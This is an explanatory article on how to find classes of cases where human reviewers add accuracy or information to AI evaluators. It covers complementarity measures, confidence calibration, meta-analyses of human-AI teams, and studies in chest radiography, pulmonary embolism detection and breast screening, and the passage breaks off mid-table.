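# Finding the cases where human overseers still outperform AI evaluators

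## How to tell whether a person adds anything to an AI's judgment

Artificial intelligence now does much of the judging that organisations once left to people, such as reading medical scans, removing posts from social networks, forecasting events, reviewing software changes and grading the answers of other AI systems. An *AI evaluator* is a system that judges such cases in place of a person or alongside one. Most organisations that use one keep some people to check or overrule it, but those people have time for only a small share of the cases, so someone has to choose which ones they see.

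Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether human reviewers add anything to an AI evaluator's judgment. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of cases and the reviewers are right on 62%. With these averages, the reviewers may be wrong wherever the AI is wrong, in which case they add nothing, or they may be right on many of the cases the AI gets wrong. To find out, one has to score both on the same cases and compare where they err. The aim is to find a *niche*, meaning a class of cases that can be recognised before the answer is known and on which using human judgment improves the result.

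### Four outcomes for every case

In an invented example, a human and an AI each judge 1,000 cases. Each case has a *reference answer*, the answer that counts as correct when scoring the human and the AI. Every case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the human and the AI are each right or wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 560 | 60 |
| **Human wrong** | 240 | 140 |

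The AI scores 80% (560 plus 240) and the human 62% (560 plus 60). The 60 cases that only the human gets right (6% of the total) are the *opportunity*. The 240 that only the AI gets right (24%) are the *deferral risk*, because handing them to a person would replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) builds its measurements on these two quantities. The cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the choice, because the score is the same whoever judges them.

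The *net gain* from replacing the AI's answers with the human's in a class of cases is the opportunity minus the deferral risk, which equals human accuracy minus AI accuracy in that class. Over all 1,000 cases in this example, it is 62% minus 80%, or minus 18 points. Replacing the AI's answer in every case would therefore lower accuracy, but replacing it only in a well-chosen class of cases might raise it.

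Choosing case by case whose judgment to use is *routing*. An *oracle router* is an imaginary one that picks a right answer whenever either source has one. It would score 86% here, and no real router can do better. Its advantage over the better of the two sources has a simple form. Write *b* for the share of cases both get right, Ω for the opportunity and *R* for the deferral risk. The human's accuracy is *b* + Ω, the AI's is *b* + *R*, and the oracle's is *b* + Ω + *R*. Subtract the larger of the first two from the oracle's and the remainder is the smaller of Ω and *R*:

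(*b* + Ω + *R*) − max(*b* + Ω, *b* + *R*) = min(Ω, *R*)

With a stronger AI, then, the opportunity sets the ceiling, and with a stronger human the deferral risk does.

A real router has no access to the reference answers. Suppose it sends 100 of the 1,000 cases to people, including 40 of the 60 opportunities, which only people get right, and 30 of the 240 risks, which only the AI gets right. The other 30 cases don't affect the score. The number of correct judgments rises from 800 to 810, a gain of one percentage point out of a possible six, even though the router found two thirds of the errors a person could have corrected. The router still found a set of cases where people outperform the AI, whereas a random 100 would have contained about 6 opportunities and 24 risks and lowered the score to 78.2%.

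All of these measures are calculated after the fact. A human-AI combination that outperforms both the human and the AI alone is usually said to show *complementarity*. In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object that complementarity can be established only once the reference answers are known, so it gives no direct guidance on whom to trust in a new case. They add that success over a whole dataset can hide failure in a subgroup, and that two bad judges may achieve complementarity while remaining bad. This is why a niche where people outperform the AI has to be recognisable in advance, for example by the language of a post or the AI's confidence.

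### Errors that coincide

How much a person could add depends on how often the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases, so it can't be worked out from their two accuracies alone. If the human and the AI in the example erred independently, both would be wrong on 0.38 × 0.20 = 7.6% of cases, but both are wrong on 14%. Shi and colleagues call this 6.4-point difference excess joint error, and it lowers each of the two cells in which the human and the AI disagree by 6.4 points. With independent errors and the same accuracies, the opportunity would be 12.4% instead of 6%, and the oracle would reach 92.4%.

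A person's errors coincide with an AI's when both rely on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026) model a person and an AI that each draw on part of a common pool of sources, and define the overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. In their model, the overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, provided the pool stays fixed, so it depends more on the field of work than on the particular system. Two AI systems may well have more overlap than an AI and a person do. Shi and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.60 between two models, compared with 0.41 between people and models, which is a reason to be wary of using a second AI as the only check on the first.

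A person can add to an AI's judgment even when their errors are correlated. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) prove in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that a combined system can beat both its members even when both do worse on the same class of cases. It helps if one does much worse on those cases and the other only slightly worse. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written patient cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than either kind alone because their mistakes were systematically different and cancelled out.

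### Confidence: calibration and discrimination

Many routers send a case to a person instead of using the AI's answer when the AI's confidence falls below a cut-off, called a *confidence threshold*. Whether this works depends on a property of the confidence score that people often confuse with another property.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of right answers. Of the answers given with 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be right. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

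How well a confidence score is calibrated doesn't determine how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the AI in the example states 80% confidence on each of the 1,000 cases. It is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of its answers are right, but the score is useless for routing because every case has the same score. Now suppose it states 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. It is far too confident about its errors, yet a threshold of 98.5% picks out all 200 of them. Engineers often rescale confidence scores to improve calibration, but a rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Calibration matters when a router compares the AI's confidence with the human's, because both must be on the same scale.

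Even if a score picked out the AI's errors perfectly, a person would have to review all 200 of them to correct 60, and would get the other 140 wrong as well. When human time is short, a score for how likely the AI is to be wrong is therefore less useful than one that compares the chance that the AI is wrong and the person right with the chance of the reverse.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

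People who defend human review say that humans "add something". They may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

Saying that a person adds something to an AI's judgment may mean that people are more accurate than the AI on some class of cases. The table tests this claim, which can be true even if people are less accurate overall. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in fact-checking, where the AI was more accurate than human raters on the full set of statements but less accurate on those where its confidence was low. If the claim holds for a class of cases, the remedy is to use the human's answer for that class.

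Saying that a person adds something to an AI's judgment may also mean that the person has information the AI lacks, even if the person's verdicts are worse. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small model in which the outcome is the sum of two quantities and some noise, *Y* = *X* + *U* + ε. The algorithm has only *X*, but uses it precisely. The expert observes both *X* and *U* but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and adds noise of their own. The algorithm can easily be the better predictor, but the expert's opinion still carries information about *U* that cannot be computed from *X*.

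Their test for such information pairs cases that look identical to the algorithm, swaps the expert's decisions within each pair, and counts the errors again. If the expert has no information beyond *X*, swapping should add errors about as often as it removes them. They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that uses nine patient characteristics such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. Judged by whether patients turned out to need hospital care, the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge were 55% accurate, while a rule that admitted patients with a score above 7 was 79% accurate. Accuracy is a harsh measure here because the physicians were being cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who needed hospital care, while the rule admitted only 73%. Among 1,000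 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the physicians' decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2, a result that chance would produce less than one time in a thousand.

So the physicians were using information that the score lacks. This may include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a physician can ask about. The sensible response is to combine the physician's decision with the score's, rather than replace the score's, or to record the missing fact and give it to the algorithm. The result also depends on those nine inputs, and an AI that reads the whole patient record may already have some of what the physicians knew.

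Amin and colleagues offer a general way to put this. Let *v* be the largest reduction in expected loss that a source of information allows if one uses it as well as possible. They define the added value of an AI to a person as the value of both sources together minus that of the person's information alone. Turned round, the added value of a person to an AI is

*v*(*H* | *A*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*A*)

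The value a person adds to an AI's judgment can be large even when *v*(*H*), the value of the person's judgment alone, is small. In one example, a doctor treats a rare disease only when its probability exceeds a certain threshold. Neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's evidence ever reaches that threshold alone, but the two combined do, so together they can reach the right decision when each would be wrong alone. The oracle router is therefore an upper limit on performance only for systems that pick one of the two answers, and pooling the evidence can in principle beat it.

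Sometimes the person defines the right answer. If the question is which of two replies a user prefers, the user's own considered choice is the reference answer, so an AI can at most predict it, and measuring the user's "accuracy" makes no sense. Only the user has this authority. A stranger who guesses what the user would like is also making a prediction, which may be worse than the AI's. People also answer differently depending on the wording and on how long they think, so somebody has to decide which of their answers counts. If an AI came to predict a person's choices almost perfectly, the choices would still be theirs, but asking them would yield little new information.

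### When the person sees the AI's answer

So far the human and the AI have judged separately, but in practice the person often sees the AI's answer while deciding, which changes the table. *Over-reliance* means following the AI's wrong advice when the person would have been right alone. *Under-reliance* means ignoring advice that would have corrected the person's mistake. Ferrario and colleagues call avoiding both *appropriate reliance*.

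Average human accuracy can rise with AI assistance even when people rely on the AI too much. In the example, the human alone is right on 560 of the 800 cases the AI gets right and 60 of the 200 it gets wrong. Suppose that seeing the AI's answers changes these counts to 720 and 20. Human accuracy rises from 62% to 74%, but the opportunity shrinks from 60 cases to 20, the oracle's ceiling drops from 86% to 82%, and the assisted human is still less accurate than the AI alone. Shi and colleagues found that humans corrected fewer AI errors under each of the two kinds of assistance they tried.

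Amin and colleagues attribute some of the harm from AI assistance to double counting. A doctor who has read a test result, and then receives an AI recommendation based on the same result, may treat the two as independent evidence. In their model, double counting is harmless when the person and the AI share little information. At intermediate overlap, a person does worse with a weak AI than with none. At high overlap, having a person decide with AI help is never the best arrangement, however strong or weak the AI is.

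The broadest experimental evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 370 effects from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, combinations performed 0.64 better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

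The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both the humans and the AI, by 0.46, where humans were better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The proposed explanation, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it. Displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

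The headline result is less discouraging than it looks for anyone seeking niches where humans still do better. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to each side in advance. The averages therefore describe AI advice to people far more than they describe routing work to one or the other. The effects also varied enormously between studies, so the mean is a poor predictor of the result in any one workplace.

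Some evidence suggested that the loss might be fading. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, the data of Vaccaro and colleagues show no overall effect in either direction for studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to search for, read and code the studies. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Combinations of human and AI beat humans alone by 0.53 but lost to the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The estimate of the loss is based on only 171 effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. In an exploratory finding, dividing the work between human and AI was associated with better results.

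Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reply in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of the original experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI errs. A typical participant did about 30 trials in one session and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included this feedback. Compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, the human–AI combination had an effect size of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap was wider, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

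The form of the exchange may also matter. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) re-analysed data from 1,621 people who received one-way advice with explanations. These people captured 21–38% of the gain available to an oracle, and they did worse than people working alone on every question that the AI got wrong. By contrast, 667 others who could converse with a language model about questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself. The two models used in these conversations, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 71% and 39% of the questions correctly on their own. Both are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so they left people many more errors to catch than those systems would.

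## Chest X-rays: finding the patients on whom radiologists add information

Alur and colleagues swapped decisions between matching patients and found that emergency physicians had information about bleeding patients that a standard risk score lacked. But their test did not identify the patients for whom this information mattered, and it needs pairs of patients whose data match. Such pairs are easy to find when the data are nine characteristics per patient, but not when they are X-rays, because no two images are identical. A later method deals with both problems by grouping patients whom the available algorithms cannot tell apart.

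### From matched pairs to groups of patients

To check whether chance could explain a swap test's result, the analyst makes 1,000 copies of the data, swapping the two judgments in each matched pair with 50% probability. If the expert made fewer errors in the real data than in almost every copy, chance is an unlikely explanation.

More pairs give stronger evidence as long as they match. Among the emergency patients, swapping within the 100 closest pairs added errors in 5 and removed them in 1, which isn't quite conclusive (*p* = 0.061). With 250 pairs the counts were 12 and 1 (*p* = 0.003). Pairing up all the patients produced 1,808 pairs, but in 265 of these the two patients differed somewhat. The expert may then seem to have extra information only because of a difference that the algorithm could use too. At a 5% significance level, the chance of such a false positive is at most

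0.05 + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ + 1/(*K* + 1)

where *L* is the number of pairs, *K* the number of shuffled copies, and ε a measure of how far the worst-matched pair departs from a fair coin toss. For identical patients ε is zero. With 1,000 pairs, an ε of just 0.001 raises the bound to 68%, so the matching has to be nearly perfect.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which of the bleeding patients benefited from a physician's judgment. They grouped 2,893 patients by identical inputs, which produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Testing each group at the 5% level would yield about 33 false positives by chance, and few groups that small could pass a test strict enough to prevent them.

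Coarser groups worked better. Each contained patients whom no simple decision rule, here a regression tree at most three levels deep, could usefully separate. This reduced more than 5,000 patient profiles to 7 groups, which were large enough to test. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that physicians add something to any rule of that type, not to any algorithm.

### Patients whom no algorithm in a class can tell apart

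Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, set out the general method and apply it to chest X-rays. The analyst first chooses a class of algorithms *F*, for instance all the products a hospital could buy. Let *Y* be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and let *f*(*X*) be an algorithm's prediction from the image *X*, a number between 0 and 1. A group of patients *S* is an *α-indistinguishable subset* if, for every algorithm *f* in the class,

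|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ α

The covariance on the left is positive if higher predictions tend to go with disease within the group, and zero if there is no such tendency. When α is small, no algorithm in the class can do much to separate the sick members of *S* from the healthy ones. Knowing that a patient belongs to the group may still be highly informative, for example if 90% of its members have the disease. An *α-multicalibrated partition* divides all patients into groups that each meet this condition, so nearly all the information the algorithms can provide about a patient is which group the patient belongs to.

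One way to build such groups is to put together patients who receive almost the same prediction from every algorithm in the class. A prediction that doesn't vary within a group can't covary with anything, and if each algorithm's predictions span a range of at most 4α, the group is α-indistinguishable. This method needs neither the algorithms' training data nor the patients' diagnoses, so a hospital can assign a new patient to a group before anyone knows the diagnosis. If the class contains infinitely many algorithms, this method fails, and the analyst instead trains a predictor step by step until no algorithm in the class can improve on it much among patients with the same predicted value.

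Within a group, the radiologist's reading comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take first the crudest possible prediction, which gives every patient in the group the group's average disease rate. Its mean squared error is Var(*Y*), the variance of the outcome. For any algorithm in the class, the error is

E[(*Y* − *f*)²] = Var(*Y*) + Var(*f*) − 2 Cov(*f*, *Y*) + (E[*Y*] − E[*f*])²

where all averages are taken within the group. The second and last terms are never negative, and the covariance is at most α. So the error is at least Var(*Y*) − 2α, which means that no algorithm in the class beats the constant prediction by more than 2α.

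Now let *H* be the radiologist's reading, also between 0 and 1, and predict *Y* with the best straight line γ + β*H*. By the standard formula for linear regression, this reduces the error of the constant prediction by Cov(*Y*, *H*)²/Var(*H*). A quantity confined to the range from 0 to 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(*Y*, *H*)². Putting the two steps together,

error with the reading ≤ error of any *f* in *F* + 2α − 4 Cov(*Y*, *H*)²

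The reading is therefore certain to beat every algorithm in the class once the absolute value of its covariance with the disease exceeds √(α/2). Even a radiologist who was reliably wrong would help, because the line would then slope downwards. But the guarantee concerns the squared error of a predicted probability, and it assumes that the analyst knows γ and β, which in practice have to be estimated from a limited number of past cases.

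### Collapsed lungs

Alur, Raghavan and Shah tried the method on atelectasis, the partial or complete collapse of a lung. Their class consisted of eight image classifiers from a public competition's leaderboard, trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. Eight radiologists read a separate test set of 500 X-rays. The majority verdict of five served as the reference answer, and the other three were the humans under test. Over all 500 images, the three radiologists and the eight algorithms performed about equally well.

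The analysts then grouped the patients by the algorithms' eight yes-or-no predictions. In one group of 148 patients, 29.6% of the total, every algorithm classified every patient as diseased. The predictions don't vary within this group, so α is zero. They do vary among the remaining 352 patients, so the guarantee is weaker there.

The three radiologists did distinguish between the 148 patients. The rates that Alur and colleagues report are consistent with only one split of the group, 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without. The last three columns of the table are calculated from those rates and do not appear in the paper.

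| | Diseased patients found | Healthy patients cleared | Accuracy | AI errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 100% | 0% | 72% | – | – |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 72% | 18 | 17 |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 66% | 20 | 29 |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 72% | 8 | 7 |

The radiologists have no advantage in plain accuracy. Replacing the algorithms' verdicts with the first radiologist's would correct 18 false alarms but miss 17 collapsed lungs, a net gain of one correct verdict among 148 patients. Using the second radiologist's verdicts would result in a net loss of nine. The paper still concludes that the radiologists outperform every algorithm on this group, because it measures performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between verdict and outcome. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer scores zero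 on that measure, however often the answer is right.

The radiologists' readings do add information. Before anyone reads the image, a patient in this group has a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. If the first radiologist says "diseased", the chance rises to 79%, and if the first radiologist says "healthy", it falls to 49%. Using these two figures instead of a flat 72% reduces the mean squared error from 0.203 to 0.187, though this slightly overstates the improvement because the figures come from the same 148 patients. Whether a hospital should care depends on what it does with the probability. If it treats everyone with a risk above 30%, the reading changes nothing. If it orders a costly procedure only above 60%, the reading determines who gets it. These patients are therefore a case for combining a radiologist's reading with the algorithms' output, but hardly for handing the decision over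 to the radiologist.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so whatever they noticed was in the image and the eight algorithms failed to extract it. Alur and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound because a physician who can also examine the patient should add more. But a better image classifier might extract what the radiologists noticed, which it could not do if they had drawn on facts outside the image. Another weakness is that the reference answer was a vote of other radiologists rather than, say, a later CT scan, so a reading habit that radiologists share would count in their favour.

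For two other conditions, fluid around the lungs and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter), at least two of the three radiologists again outperformed the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients. Results looked similar for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs, but there were too few cases to be confident.

Alur and colleagues tested a larger class of algorithms on a different task, in which people guessed from a group's photograph whether the group had solved an escape-room puzzle. The class consisted of all regression trees up to five levels deep that used 33 features of each photograph. A predictor that no such tree could much improve on was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best of four sets of human participants. The guesses of all four sets still carried information within each of the three groups of photographs that the predictor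 produced. But the trees had only the 33 features and people had the whole photograph, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that analyses the image directly.

The eight lung classifiers date from 2021 or earlier, and newer systems work quite differently. The system in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* uses technology from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Its developers adapted it with 384,208 images from two public collections and 11,156 more from hospital patients. Their evaluation included a prospective study, which follows new patients instead of using old records. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) tested a model that handles both images and text as an assistant for writing radiology reports. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*,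 Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose AI models with human experts and classified the models' visual reasoning errors.

The figure of 148 patients doesn't apply to any of these systems. Adding an algorithm to the class can only split the groups further, and a newer model may well separate patients whom the eight older ones grouped together. A hospital that buys one of these systems would have to form the groups again and repeat the comparison with its own radiologists.

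### Showing radiologists the AI's prediction

The radiologists in the collapsed-lung data did not see the algorithms' answers, but hospitals often show radiologists the AI's prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment to test how well this works. Professional radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without the AI's prediction, and with and without contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have.

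The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions on average did not. The predictions had some value, but the radiologists made two errors in using them. They gave the predictions too little weight, an error known as *automation neglect*, and they double-counted evidence by treating the predictions as independent of their own reading of the same image.

A hypothetical example shows why these errors don't simply cancel. Suppose disease and health are equally likely beforehand, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction, each taken alone, imply an 80% probability of disease, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two rest on unrelated evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If both rest on the same shadow in the image, the second adds nothing and 80% remains correct. A radiologist who assumes independence but gives the AI half its proper weight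 multiplies 4 by 2 instead of by 4 and arrives at 8 to 1, or 89%, in both cases, which is too low when the evidence is unrelated and too high when it is the same.

A radiologist who never sees the prediction can't make either mistake. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that, unless training or a better display corrects these errors, cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. The August 2026 version of their paper reports the same lack of improvement and the same two errors. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experimental study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect and compares its results with the radiologists' data.

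The experiment used an older AI. According to *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, the predictions came from a model trained on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and the 324 patient cases came from Stanford University's healthcare system. A stronger AI would change the balance between the options, and one that could use the contextual information would reduce the radiologists' advantage.

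### How the cost of a radiologist's time changes the choice

The data from the experiment are available to other researchers as Collab-CXR. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) used the part in which 159 radiologists gave probabilities for the 324 X-rays. They compared the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with AI assistance on two diagnoses, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (which affects the outline of the heart and the central part of the chest).

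If someone gives a disease the probability *p*, and *y* is 1 or 0 depending on whether the patient has it, the score is 1 − |*p* − *y*|. The analysis subtracts a penalty *c* whenever a radiologist takes part. With a penalty of 0.02, consulting a radiologist is worthwhile only if it moves the stated probability at least two percentage points closer to the truth on average. Gao and colleagues used 259 of the X-rays to choose the best single arrangement at each penalty and to train a router that chooses an arrangement for each case. They tested both on the other 65.

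| Cost of a radiologist's time | Best single arrangement | Router's use of radiologists: airspace opacity | Router's use of radiologists: cardiomediastinal abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Radiologist with AI | 94% | 79% |
| 0.02 | Radiologist with AI | 54% | 2% |
| 0.05 | AI alone | 8% | 0% |
| 0.10 | AI alone | 0% | 0% |

If the radiologist's time isn't counted, the best single arrangement is a radiologist assisted by AI, which Agarwal and colleagues would rarely use. The comparison is imperfect because Gao and colleagues pick one arrangement for all cases here, whereas Agarwal and colleagues consider the best way to assign each case. But Gao and colleagues' router, which assigns cases individually, also involves a radiologist in most of them when the radiologist's time isn't counted. AI assistance may therefore be more useful than Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion suggests, at least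 under that assumption.

The results also differ between the two diagnoses, which the averages don't show. For airspace opacity, assisted radiologists scored 0.771 on the test images and the AI alone scored 0.697. For cardiomediastinal abnormalities, assisted radiologists scored 0.743 and the AI alone scored 0.768. Even if radiologists' time were free, a hospital with these figures would have them assess only airspace opacity and leave cardiomediastinal abnormalities to the AI. The type of diagnosis is the simplest kind of niche because it is known in advance.

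The analysis covers only 65 X-rays, and a different selection could easily change gaps of two or three hundredths. The score also rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the probability of disease is 70% can expect to score 0.58 by reporting 70%, but 0.70 by reporting 100%. Part of the gap between radiologists and AI may therefore reflect how extreme their stated probabilities are rather than how much information they extract from the image.

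### Telling clinicians that the AI has withheld its prediction

A hospital that assigns some cases to people has to decide what to tell those people about the AI. Researchers usually estimate the benefit of this arrangement by assuming that people are as accurate on cases the AI hands over as they are when working without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

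The clinicians read descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray and laboratory results. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease commonly cause it, alone or together. The clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment for each condition. They judged three patients without AI and then six with an AI that gave a score for each condition. Of the clinicians, 125 were randomly assigned to see all the scores. The other 134 saw, in place of some scores, a message that the model deferred to them.

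The researchers withheld the AI's wrong scores, which they identified from the known diagnoses. No hospital could do this with a new patient. To imitate an imperfect system, they also withheld a few correct scores, about 11% of the total withheld. The experiment therefore tests how clinicians respond when an almost ideal router hands them a case, not how well an AI can recognise its own errors.

| Decisions on which the AI was wrong (or withheld its score) | Accuracy | Unnecessary treatments | Missed treatments |
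|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI score withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The rate of unnecessary treatment is the share of decisions about patients without the condition in which clinicians treated them anyway, and the rate of missed treatment is the share of decisions about patients with the condition in which clinicians didn't treat them. Seeing wrong scores increased both rates. Withholding the scores brought unnecessary treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. Overall accuracy was 55%, compared with 62% without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The increase in missed treatments was significant, and missing a treatment may be the more dangerous error for patients who can't breathe properly.

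Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a missing AI score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm before continuing that the AI might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition. Another possible reason is that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. In an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues on a conservation task, where people saw either all of the AI's output or none, deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions, so the problem may come from showing some scores and hiding others.

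Clinicians who had never used decision-support tools missed 13 percentage points more treatments with AI than without it. For those who had used such tools, the increase was only 2 points. Practice may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and the study was too small to separate these influences. Everyone also judged the cases without AI first, so tiredness could account for some of the decline with AI. It could not explain the difference between the two randomly assigned AI groups.

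These clinicians followed wrong predictions too readily, while the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave predictions too little weight. These findings can both be true, because someone who on average gives an AI's predictions half the weight they should will still shift their judgment in the wrong direction whenever the AI is wrong.

### Pulmonary embolism scans in everyday practice

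Experiments last about an hour, and nobody's health depends on the answers. By contrast, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists at a large academic health system over several years. Between August 2019 and July 2022, the health system introduced an AI tool at eight sites to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The images were 117,063 CT scans rather than X-rays, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue with an orange alert and a picture of the suspicious region.

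Radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but some gap would appear even if radiologists were never wrong. Suppose 15% of scans show a clot and the tool matches the average in published studies, detecting 88% of clots and correctly clearing 86% of scans without one. About 98% of its negative results would then be right, but only 53% of its positive ones, because patients without clots, who produce the false alarms, greatly outnumber patients with them. Perfect radiologists would agree with the tool at these same rates. The 84% agreement with positive results might therefore mean that this tool is considerably better than average, or that radiologists accept many false alarms.

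Radiologists also came to reject fewer of the tool's positive results, from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second, after which the share levelled off. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Mortality stayed roughly the same after the tool arrived, although the number of scans per radiologist each month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. That is some evidence against large harms, but death rates are not sensitive enough to reveal a modest change in the number of missed clots.

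Radiologists also varied widely in how often they rejected positive results, with some rejecting half and others almost none. Those who took a closer look at the tool's alerts moderately often, hovering the mouse over 26% of them, agreed with 91% of positive results. Agreement was 81% among those who did so rarely (8%) or often (45%). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret this to mean that some radiologists disagree because they bypass the tool and others because they examine its findings closely. If so, a rejection is probably more informative when the radiologist has checked the alert than when they have ignored it, and a hospital could use its own usage records to tell which happened.

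Finding the scans on which radiologists improve on the tool requires knowing who was right when they disagreed. Follow-up scans offer a little evidence. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the tool, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot and the tool's result was negative, 54% of the follow-up scans were negative according to both. The radiologist may have been mistaken the first time, or treatment may have dissolved a real clot in the meantime. Patients who return for a second scan within a month are also unlikely to be typical. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the more or less random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate how the tool affects diagnostic skill and patients' health.

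## Breast screening: which mammograms still need a radiologist

The records that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied rarely showed who was right when a radiologist and the AI disagreed about a blood clot. Breast screening gives firmer answers because most women come back about every two years and cancer registries record tumours diagnosed between screenings.

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either has doubts, a meeting of radiologists often decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. Only about 6 in 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images. *Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that screening finds, and *specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next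 screening.

### Dividing exams by risk score

An AI system for mammography scores each exam by how suspicious it looks. Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, uses a scale from 1 to 10, calibrated so that each score covers about a tenth of all exams. A screening programme can divide the scale into bands and decide who reads the exams in each band. Researchers have tried three main designs.

| Design | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
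|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer readers for low scores | One radiologist | One radiologist, with the AI's marks on the image | Two radiologists, with the AI's marks |
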